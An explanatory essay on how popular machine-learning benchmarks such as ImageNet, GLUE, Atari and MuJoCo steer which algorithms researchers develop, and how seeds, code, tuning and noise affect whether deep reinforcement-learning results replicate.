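# How popular benchmarks shape machine-learning algorithms, and how well deep reinforcement-learning results reproduce

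## Benchmarks, reinforcement learning and what it means to reproduce a result

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared task or set of tasks, with a score, that researchers use to compare algorithms. Someone who proposes a new algorithm usually runs it on an established benchmark and reports a higher score than a baseline, an existing algorithm used for comparison. Researchers do much of this work on a few benchmarks: ImageNet for recognising images and, in reinforcement learning, a collection of Atari video games and a collection of simulated robots. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks of many layers.

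Relying on so few tests raises two questions: how much a benchmark's popularity determines which algorithms people develop, and how often the gains reported in deep reinforcement-learning papers reappear when someone repeats the experiment with different random numbers, code or settings. The questions are connected because researchers keep the methods that score best, even when part of the score came from luck or patient tuning.

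### From DARPA's speech tests to ImageNet

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace benchmarking back to a funding problem. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, paid for much of early artificial intelligence, and researchers repeatedly promised results within months or years that they failed to deliver. For example, in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. After many such disappointments and large budget cuts, DARPA's staff had no good way to tell whether a project was making progress.

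The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts that the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne proposed stricter evaluation of speech recognition in the mid-1980s. Wayne had the National Institute of Standards and Technology produce shared collections of recorded speech, and judged systems by how well they recognised it. One of the first collections, TIMIT, appeared as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. It held about five hours of speech, ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already split into training and test parts. The computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church later called the arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Researchers also came to use this measure, meant for funders, as a target in their daily work. Church recalled that researchers who had first objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour.

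Freiesleben and Zezulka list four parts of a benchmark of this kind: a learning problem, a standard dataset divided into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a 1998 set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, had all four. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept the leaderboard on his personal web page. In February 1999, the error rates listed there ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a set of neural networks. A support vector machine, a rival type of method, had 0.8%. According to *Datasets*, support vector machines were competitive with neural networks on the digit benchmarks of that generation, and this was one reason interest in neural networks declined in the 1990s. Neural networks proved clearly better only on later, larger benchmarks. If that account is right, the digit benchmarks helped turn research away from the better family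 of methods because they were too easy to separate the two.

The larger benchmark was ImageNet. ImageNet is a database, first published in 2009, that grew to over 14 million labelled photographs, but researchers mostly use the name for the yearly contest drawn from it, which ran from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the set-up. An algorithm trains on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, such as a breed of dog. It then makes five guesses for each of 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers keep secret. The score is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong.

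In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The random choice of test photographs would change an error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so chance could not explain the gap. The next year, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks like AlexNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, by which time the best programs made fewer errors than a trained human, whose error rate was roughly 5%.

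*Academic competitions* (2023), a review of such contests, describes the ImageNet challenge as a catalyst and test bed for these methods, not the source of the ideas behind them. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest held from 2006 to 2009 to predict film ratings, played a similar role. It made matrix factorisation the leading technique for recommending films, although researchers had proposed it for that purpose in 1998. In both cases the benchmark strongly influenced which existing ideas became dominant. This influence has since become a norm, which Freiesleben and Zezulka, citing Moritz Hardt, call the "iron rule" of machine learning. Under this rule, researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score on a relevant benchmark.

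### Reinforcement learning through one agent

ImageNet tests supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the learning program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward rather than correct answers. The reward is a number that is higher when the agent does well.

For example, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, on seven Atari games, including Breakout, where the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The state is the situation in which the agent must choose an action. For DQN, it consists of the last four screen images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. Each image is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. An action is a joystick command, and the reward is the change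 in the game's score. An episode is one game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward in an episode. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy with a high return.

During training most agents maximise a slightly different quantity, in which later rewards count for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Discounting encourages the agent to score sooner, but published results give the undiscounted score.

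DQN learns in a cycle:

1. The network takes in the state and puts out one number per action, its estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. These estimates are the Q-values.
2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one, so as to discover alternatives. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
3. The program stores the step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of the last million frames.
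4. It draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network so that each estimate moves towards the reward actually received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

In the fourth step, the estimate moves towards a target that is itself partly an estimate by the same network. The target therefore shifts as the network learns, whereas in supervised learning the targets are fixed.

A second difference, which matters more for reproducibility, is that an agent's own behaviour produces its training data, whereas the photographs in ImageNet stay the same whatever the network does. Mnih and colleagues give an example. If the agent currently rates "left" as the best move, most of its new data will come from the left-hand side of the screen, and if it starts to prefer "right", most will come from the right. They warn that such loops can trap the network in a poor solution or make its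 estimates diverge, and the random draws from memory in step 4 exist partly to damp them. The loops also matter because training involves chance. A run is one complete training of one algorithm on one task, and every run uses random numbers to set the network's starting weights, make exploratory moves and choose stored steps. The seed is the number that fixes these draws. Supervised learning uses random numbers too, but an agent's random draws also affect the data it collects. A small accident early in a run can therefore grow, because it changes what the agent experiences next and hence what it learns.

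Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) report in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that some repeat runs of their algorithm learned to complete a circuit in a car-racing game while others never learned to drive sensibly, so an average over the runs would not describe any of them.

### The Atari and MuJoCo tasks

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that presents games for the Atari 2600, a home console of 1977, to learning agents. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted a test of general competence, with games that were varied, interesting, and made by people with no stake in the outcome. An agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels at 60 frames a second, and answers with one of 18 joystick commands; the reward is normally the change in score. Because scores differ wildly between games, researchers convert them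 into human-normalised scores:

(agent − random play) / (human − random play)

On this scale, random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1. In the game H.E.R.O., the original experiments recorded 712 points for random play, 6,087 for a human and 6,459 for the best learning agent, which gives the agent a normalized score of about 1.07. The result depends on the choice of human, though. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner, who scored −2 in Boxing while random play scored −1, so the formula gives a meaningless result for that game. Later work settled on an expert player's scores.

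How long the agent may practise also varies. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) uses both common regimes. In the longer one, the agent trains for 200 million frames per game, more than five weeks of continuous play. The shorter one, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 agent steps, about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. In 2013, DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games, and by 2020, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a program had succeeded in 57. The shorter regime still leaves room for improvement and needs far less computing time.

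MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that simulates bodies, joints and contacts. In its best-known tasks, an agent must make a simulated robot move forward as fast as possible. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner. The state consists of joint angles and velocities, and the action sets a turning force at each joint, so actions are continuous, whereas Atari games have a small set of discrete actions. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward formulas. HalfCheetah's reward is for forward movement, minus a penalty for effort, and Hopper's also includes a bonus for keeping a healthy posture.

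Such tasks had circulated for years, but Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) complained in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* that the lack of a commonly adopted benchmark made progress hard to measure. They released 31 tasks, using MuJoCo to simulate the walking and running ones. They also noted that because falling and effort both reduced reward in these tasks, an untrained robot could settle into standing still or diving slowly forward. A few weeks later, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, put Atari games and MuJoCo robots behind one programming interface. That interface became the de facto standard, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes Gym's maintained successor.

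Neither collection has a hidden test set like ImageNet's secret labels. Brockman and colleagues pointed out that without one, somebody has to check whether an algorithm has merely been fitted to the tasks it was tried on, for instance through tuning. To address this problem for Atari, Bellemare and colleagues had proposed tuning on five games and then testing once on fifty others. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that later researchers followed this procedure inconsistently. Some tuned on the entire suite, and others tuned separately for each game.

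### Six algorithms

Six algorithms recur in research on these benchmarks. Two of them choose from a fixed set of actions, so researchers use them mainly on Atari.

- DQN (2013) is the agent described above.
- Rainbow (2017) is DQN with six later improvements combined, among them more frequent replay of surprising steps and a correction for overestimated Q-values. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, tested it on 57 games.

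The other four can handle continuous actions, but DQN cannot do so directly because it has to compare every available action. Even with only three settings per joint, an arm with seven joints has 2,187 combinations.

- DDPG, or Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (2015), is the algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues. It adds a second network that puts out an action directly, and trains it to choose actions that the Q-value network rates highly.
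- TRPO, or Trust Region Policy Optimization, comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. It adjusts the policy itself and limits how far each update may shift the probabilities of actions, so that one bad step cannot ruin a good policy.
- PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization (2017), pursues the same aim as TRPO with a simpler rule, which removes the incentive to move a probability beyond a set range in one update.
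- SAC, or Soft Actor-Critic (2018), resembles DDPG but also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, which sustains exploration.

### Reproducing and replicating

To reproduce a result is to get it again from the same code and settings. To replicate it is to reach the same conclusion with new seeds, new code or new settings. Some authors swap the two words, but the distinction is worth keeping because a successful reproduction confirms only that the published program yields the published numbers, even if those numbers came from a lucky seed. Readers care more about whether one algorithm is better than another, and only replication provides evidence about that.

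Two attempts at the same experiment can differ in at least five ways:

- The seed, which changes every random choice in a run.
- The code. An implementation is a particular program that carries out an algorithm, and two people who work from the same paper must each fill in whatever it leaves out.
- The hyperparameters, settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network). Rainbow has so many that Hessel and colleagues could not search all combinations. They began with the values in the original papers and tuned only the most sensitive ones by hand.
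- The task settings. On Atari these include how many frames the agent skips between decisions, and whether a training episode ends with the loss of one life or of the whole game. Brockman and colleagues gave each Gym task a version number because scores from before and after a change to a task are not comparable.
- The scoring. Duan and colleagues averaged the return over the whole of training, which favours fast learners. Hessel and colleagues took the best snapshot of the agent and tested it again at the end. The same run can look mediocre on one measure and excellent on the other.

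Peter Henderson and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2018. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that they showed that hyperparameters, seeds, the choice of task and the codebase all influenced experimental results. Researchers have to measure how large each effect is and whether it is large enough to reverse a comparison.

### The feedback loop as a hypothesis

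The two questions meet in a proposed feedback loop:

1. A benchmark becomes popular, perhaps because it is convenient or because a striking result appeared on it.
2. Reviewers, who advise conferences and journals on which papers to accept, come to expect results on it.
3. Methods that score well there get published, and methods that score badly mostly do not.
4. Other researchers reuse the code and settings of the published methods.
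5. They build new methods on top and test them on the same benchmark, which makes it more popular still.

Individual links in this chain are easy to find. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) justifies using the ALE on the grounds that most reinforcement-learning publications since its release had used it, so comparison with existing research required it. Rainbow inherits DQN's design and evaluation procedure, and many settings from DQN's successors. DDPG borrows DQN's memory of past steps. Duan and colleagues compared algorithms using the DDPG hyperparameters that Lillicrap and colleagues had published. These choices are sensible because standard tests make results comparable and reuse saves work, so examples of reuse alone cannot show that the loop changes a field's direction.

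The loop would do harm if step 3 selected for the wrong things. A benchmark may happen to suit some algorithms more than others, which is called the benchmark lottery. Noise could also determine which method wins. If ten equally good methods each get one score that varies randomly around the same true level, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above that level. If the field then publishes the winner and builds on it, it is building on a method chosen by luck. AlexNet's lead of nearly ten percentage points was far too large for this to matter, but many reported gains in reinforcement learning are much smaller relative to the spread between runs.

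A simpler alternative to the hypothesis is that good algorithms win on any reasonable benchmark, and a benchmark's popularity only determines where they win first. If benchmarks do shape the field, algorithms should change rank when the benchmark changes, and a search for new algorithms should find different ones on different tasks. If noise and tuning contribute to the loop, published gains should shrink when other people repeat the experiments. Stable rankings and lasting gains would favour the simpler explanation.

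## Why a popular benchmark could favour some algorithms

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method can look superior for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the algorithm. The method has to suit the tasks researchers currently treat as standard, and arrive when it can use the techniques already developed for those tasks.

### Tasks, reviewers and accumulated tricks

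The people who assemble a benchmark decide which abilities count. Many benchmarks are now suites, which combine the scores from several tasks into one, usually by averaging. Averaging favours all-rounders, so a model that is excellent at one task and poor at another can rank below a model that is fairly good at both, even though someone who needs only the first task would prefer the specialist. Overlap between tasks also gives some abilities hidden extra weight. For example, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a suite of 19 image tasks, includes two that use the same pictures of simple shapes, so a model that does well on those pictures benefits twice. When Dehghani and colleagues recomputed the rankings of several suites using only some of the tasks, the winner often changed.

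Reviewers often object that a paper leaves out a well-known dataset or falls short of the best score on another, so researchers tend to choose benchmarks that reviewers are likely to accept. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pre-trained language models, which are networks trained on a large body of text before they learn a specific task. All of them used GLUE, a suite of English-language tests. Reviewers may also ask for a benchmark regardless of its quality. SNLI tests whether a program can tell if one sentence implies another, but programs could often guess the answer after reading only one of the two sentences. Researchers saw SNLI as mandatory for almost any work on the problem because it was the standard test.

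Researchers also learn how to do well on a particular benchmark. Two of GLUE's tasks have only a few thousand training examples, and researchers discovered that models do much better on them after training on MultiNLI, a GLUE task with 393,000 examples. This soon became common practice. Many people reuse not only code and hyperparameters but also the trained weights of an earlier network, which usually can't be loaded into a network with a different structure. A completely new approach therefore has to compete with methods that others have tuned for years.

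A benchmark can also become popular because it shows a method's strengths. According to Dehghani and colleagues, a test of whether models match verbs to their subjects became more popular once researchers used it to show that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, had an advantage over newer designs.

### GLUE and the Transformer

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE from existing datasets. Dehghani and colleagues point out that most of its tasks ask a model to compare pieces of text. They count seven such tasks out of eight, whereas Wang and colleagues list nine tasks, seven using pairs of sentences and two using single sentences. In several tasks, the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other. For example, one of GLUE's diagnostic questions uses the fact that "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not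 flying", but not the reverse.

Tasks like this suit the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. For each word, a Transformer computes how relevant every other word in the input is and weights their information accordingly. When the input is two sentences joined together, it also compares words across the two, which researchers call cross-attention. A convolutional network, the type that won ImageNet, combines each word with its near neighbours and has no comparable way to match one sentence against another. A high GLUE score could therefore mean that a model represents text well, or just that its design fits the format. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged people to develop convolutional language models.

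Several of the same researchers had already compared the two designs in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021). They trained convolutional networks and Transformers of about the same size on the same web text. On MultiNLI, the convolutional networks got about 75% of the answers right and the Transformers about 84%. Adding a single layer of cross-attention to the convolutional networks raised their accuracy to about 83%. On seven tasks that involve only one text at a time, such as spotting abusive comments, the two designs seem to have done about equally well. The best convolutional network beat the Transformer on six of them, but three convolutional variants competed against one Transformer, and some margins were tiny. In question classification, for example, the scores were 94.2% and 93.6%, a difference of three questions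 out of 500.

These results support the claim that GLUE's format favours Transformers. But one extra layer closed most of the gap, so the format alone probably does not explain why Transformers displaced convolutional networks in language research.

It is also debatable whether the format is unfair. Wang and colleagues wanted to encourage methods that relate sentences to each other, because such methods had been important in translation and question answering. Dehghani and colleagues reply that cross-attention is often too slow in practice, because the network must process every pair of texts together. Comparing one query with a million documents would mean running it a million times.

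### The hardware lottery

The benchmark lottery resembles the earlier "hardware lottery", Hooker's (2020) term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the slow acceptance of deep neural networks. By 1963 researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, and by 1989 they had combined it with deep convolutional networks. But training such networks requires a huge number of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors did mostly one after another. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, could do many at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised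 cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

The easy digit benchmarks of the 1990s may also have contributed to the delay. Both factors could have played a part, since AlexNet depended on GPUs as well as a large dataset, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Hardware and benchmarks can also reinforce each other. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very inefficiently on GPUs, which are best at the large matrix multiplications that standard networks use. A method that is too slow to train at full scale will not get a competitive score on a large benchmark, so fewer people will have a reason to build hardware for it.

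*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips designed for Transformers, which could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text. It also acknowledges that progress can be faster when everyone works on methods that run well on current hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware design, for instance by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. This remedy is slow, since Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. A new benchmark usually costs far less, so a bad choice of benchmark should be easier to correct.

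### Treating a few datasets as general tests

Winning on one benchmark matters more when researchers draw conclusions beyond that benchmark. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that people treat ImageNet as a measure of general visual ability and GLUE as a measure of general language understanding. They consider this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

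Part of their evidence is how the creators of these benchmarks chose the contents. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. In a 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. The creators of GLUE informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward file formats and whether existing models already did too well. Raji and colleagues call the resulting collections samples of convenience. To measure a general ability, the creators would have needed to choose tasks systematically or based on a theory of that ability.

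Freiesleben and Zezulka make a related point but are more optimistic. They think a benchmark score can support a claim about new examples from the same source if the test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough. Researchers need further assumptions to claim progress on image classification in general, but they can collect evidence for or against each one.

Raji and colleagues also describe how chess, a popular test for AI in the 1960s, seems to have steered research. The methods that worked best were deep searches through possible moves and the minimax rule, which picks the move with the best outcome if the opponent always replies as strongly as possible. Citing the historian Nathan Ensmenger, they say that these methods came to dominate the development of algorithms, while researchers neglected other problems and approaches. Raji and colleagues would keep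 benchmarks for testing specific, clearly described tasks, and they recommend other methods, such as analysing a model's errors, for studying broader abilities.

### How noise can pick the winner

Dehghani and colleagues also warn that an algorithm will eventually rank first by chance if researchers compare single scores without testing for statistical significance.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an algorithm's true average return on some task is 300 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points between seeds. Twenty teams each make a change to the algorithm that has no effect on its returns, then train it with five seeds and report the average.

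1. An average over five seeds varies less than a single run. Its standard deviation is 20/√5 ≈ 8.94 points.
2. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the highest of twenty will be, on average, 1.867 of these standard deviations above the true value. This number comes from the formula 20 ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁹ dx, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x.
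3. The best of the twenty averages is therefore expected to be 1.867 × 8.94 ≈ 16.7 points too high.

So the winning team will typically report a return of about 317, even if nobody cheats. If the winners do not know about the other nineteen attempts, they will calculate that a useless change would do this well only about 3% of the time, and will call the result significant by the usual 5% threshold.

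Now suppose that the winning method becomes the next baseline, and that another team finds a real improvement of 10 points. If this team runs its own method with five seeds and compares the result with the published score of 317, it has only about a 23% chance of beating the baseline. If it also reruns the baseline with five new seeds, the baseline's expected score falls back to 300, and the chance rises to about 79%. Copying published scores therefore makes modest but real improvements look like failures. Yet if twenty more teams each try a useless change, there is a 47% chance that at least one will beat 317 and raise the baseline again.

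Rerunning the baseline corrects the inflated score but does not show that the change was useless. The change does no harm, so it will probably stay in the code, and later researchers may copy it and tune other settings around it.

Noise is less likely to determine which team comes first when the real differences are larger. If one of the original twenty teams had a real improvement of 30 points and the rest had none, that team would come first about nine times out of ten. With an improvement of 10 points, it would come first about a quarter of the time. Using more seeds also reduces the expected exaggeration, from 16.7 points to about 8.3 with twenty seeds per team.

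### The case for benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the main criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research goals and encourage gaming. But AI has made real progress, and he says this has come mainly from competition for higher scores, so benchmarks must have worked in some sense. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a description of this research at the institute, adds that benchmarks are the only check on machine-learning researchers' otherwise "anything goes" approach.

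Hardt attributes this success to model rankings carrying over to new data even though scores do not. A model that gets 90% on one dataset may score much lower on a similar one, but the better of two models usually stays ahead. For example, more than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a small dataset of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Developers often tried out designs on it before moving to ImageNet, and the rankings of popular models on the two datasets largely agree. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the main ImageNet designs even kept their order on a dataset that researchers had made as different from ImageNet as they could. If rankings were this stable everywhere, the choice of benchmark would have little effect on which algorithm wins.

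The designs in these comparisons had already succeeded in the ImageNet era, so we can learn little from their stable order about approaches that researchers abandoned early because of poor scores. Hardt also does not claim that rankings are equally stable for language models. Some of these models were trained on more text that resembles the test, so a worse model may score higher simply because it was better prepared. In suites with many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones.

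A second argument for benchmarks comes from fields that lack a standard one. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Researchers have made little use of the data from the famous Netflix Prize since the competition. They choose from several other datasets, such as the MovieLens film ratings, and also test differently. Some hold back a random part of the data for testing and others the most recent part. Some measure how many of the items a user liked appear among the top recommendations, while others use scores that also reward ranking those items higher. In one case, changing the measure changed the ranking of the same methods.

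With this much freedom, researchers can choose a test that suits their own method, perhaps without realising it. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery" and say it can slow a field down while creating an illusion of progress. They also cite researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, who blamed a decade of stagnation on comparing new methods with weak baselines.

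The critics want to improve benchmarks rather than abolish them. Dehghani and colleagues recommend clear instructions for using each benchmark, limits on tuning, and regular changes to the test data. They also want reviewers to treat scores as a basic check on a new idea rather than demand a new best score. Some language-processing conferences have already told reviewers not to reject a paper just because it falls short of the best score.

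### What would have happened otherwise

The two sides agree that benchmarks direct researchers' effort. Dehghani and colleagues themselves ask how much progress researchers would have made if they had put the same time, talent and computing power into other methods. That question is harder to answer, because nobody can repeat the 2010s without ImageNet. Hooker notes that it is similarly hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

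Without that comparison, historical examples cannot show how large the effect is. Chess may have held back other approaches in the 1960s, but those approaches might have failed anyway. The GLUE example includes a measurement, a gap of about nine percentage points that shrinks to about one, but it covers only one task and two types of network. Hardt's argument has a similar weakness. The field made progress while using benchmarks, but this does not show that it would have made less progress with different ones. Hardt calls the benchmarks' success "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

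The effect of noise is easier to measure, because it depends mainly on how much results vary between seeds, how large the real improvements are, and how many attempts researchers make for each one they publish. Researchers can estimate the first two by running more seeds, but the number of unpublished attempts is much harder to find out.

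## What counts of papers and datasets show

Researchers have counted published papers to find out which benchmarks their colleagues use, but nobody can count the failed attempts. Much of the work in machine learning uses a small number of datasets. It is less clear why, or whether this affects which algorithms people develop.

### A few datasets account for most of the use

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used data from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers catalogued machine-learning papers and the datasets used in them. In June 2021 the site had 4,384 datasets, linked to 60,647 papers. Some links were wrong, because the site's software could link a paper to any dataset whose name appeared several times in the text. Koch and colleagues dropped doubtful entries and small tasks, which left 26,691 papers on 133 tasks,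 and tracked dataset use from 2015 to 2020.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it describes how unevenly the researchers working on one task spread their work over the datasets. It is 0 if they use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. If n is the number of datasets and xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, the formula is:

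G = n/(n − 1) × (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n × total number of uses)

For example, suppose a task has four datasets, and researchers have used them 70, 10, 10 and 10 times.

1. The popular dataset differs from each of the other three by 60 uses. The sum counts every pair twice, so it comes to 2 × 3 × 60 = 360.
2. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 100 = 800 gives 0.45.
3. Multiplying by 4/3, a correction for small samples, gives 0.60.

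By 2020, the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, that rise would take the leading dataset's share from about 62% to 70%. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, where its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

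The Gini coefficient can rise even when the leading datasets' share of use falls. If researchers add four new datasets to the example and use each of them once, the coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.77, while the leading dataset's share falls from 70% to 67%. Many rarely used new datasets could therefore look like growing concentration. Koch and colleagues report that their result largely held with other measures, so such datasets probably don't fully explain it.

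Researchers create many datasets that others rarely use. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were made for that task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of use. Borrowed datasets made up 71.9% of use in the median computer-vision task, but only 27.4% in the median language-processing task. Image generation is an extreme case: only 7.49% of papers reported tests on datasets designed for generating images, and many used ImageNet instead.

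Koch and colleagues also found that datasets introduced by twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses they could trace. They suggest that this lets a few powerful organisations shape the field's research agenda, but say that testing this was beyond their study's scope.

At least one specialised field shows similar inequality. *LAND* (2026), which covers datasets for neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computing, also reports a high Gini coefficient for citations. Most papers that introduce such a dataset cite only one earlier neuromorphic dataset.

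### How benchmarks become popular and fade

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) tracked 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from 2008 to mid-2021 collected from the same website. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates.

Ott and colleagues plotted how the best score changed over time on the 654 benchmarks with enough data. Some benchmarks have several measures, so this produced 1,079 curves, which a program sorted by shape.

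- 460 curves rose fairly steadily, as ImageNet's did.
- 378 rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 stayed nearly flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

A curve can level off because the benchmark is almost solved, because methods have stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest. It is impossible to tell which from the curves alone. The curves also cover only about a sixth of the benchmarks, those with repeated attempts.

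Ott and colleagues counted a benchmark as disbanded in the year of its last reported result. Very few were disbanded before 2020, and the number was highest in 2021. Part of that increase probably arises because a benchmark looks disbanded if its next result came too late to be included in the data. They also checked 365 papers that cited 20 randomly chosen datasets, and estimated that the website had only about a third of the record-setting results. This estimate is rough because only 14 of the papers contained such a result.

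Dataset use was also very uneven. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of computer-vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%. But when Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets with first results in 2018, matching the rest took the top 22% of language datasets and the top 21% of vision datasets. Age therefore seems to explain some of the inequality, since older datasets have had longer to accumulate papers.

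Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones to find out what makes a dataset popular. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20%. Researchers had also used the popular datasets for more kinds of task, but that could be a result of popularity rather than a cause, because people are more likely to find new uses for a dataset they already know. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. The study did not measure how good the datasets were, so it cannot show whether the better ones became popular.

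A more recent count seems to point the other way. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted the benchmarks that 11 major AI developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks in 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer each, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. They call this a fragmented landscape, in which it is hard to compare models from different companies.

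These numbers are compatible with the earlier ones, because a few popular benchmarks can account for a large share of use while most benchmarks have few users. Baack and colleagues did find some widely used benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They also counted companies' announcements rather than research papers, and companies can choose whichever tests make a new model look good. The number of available tests is growing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of AI safety benchmarks in which about 46% dated from 2023 alone.

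### Did benchmarking narrow the field to deep learning?

The counts so far cover tests, but Koch and Peterson (2024) also counted methods in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger deep neural networks.

The study's evidence includes 45 interviews, archival documents and 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 at 14 major conferences. The study used keywords associated with five approaches to AI to estimate how quickly new papers on each were appearing. The rate of new deep-learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other four stayed roughly level. Because the field as a whole was growing fast, the share of papers on those four approaches shrank.

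Koch and Peterson attribute the shift partly to benchmarks rewarding small improvements. If researchers need a record score for a paper, their safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. Many early machine-learning papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these plots.

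The timing makes it difficult to blame benchmarks alone. DARPA held its first speech-recognition contest of this kind in 1987. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method, narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, then beat it decisively the following year. Many linguists had dismissed the statistical approach, so these results fairly clearly helped change researchers' minds. But over the next 25 years, decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had periods of popularity, even though benchmarks had spread through the field.

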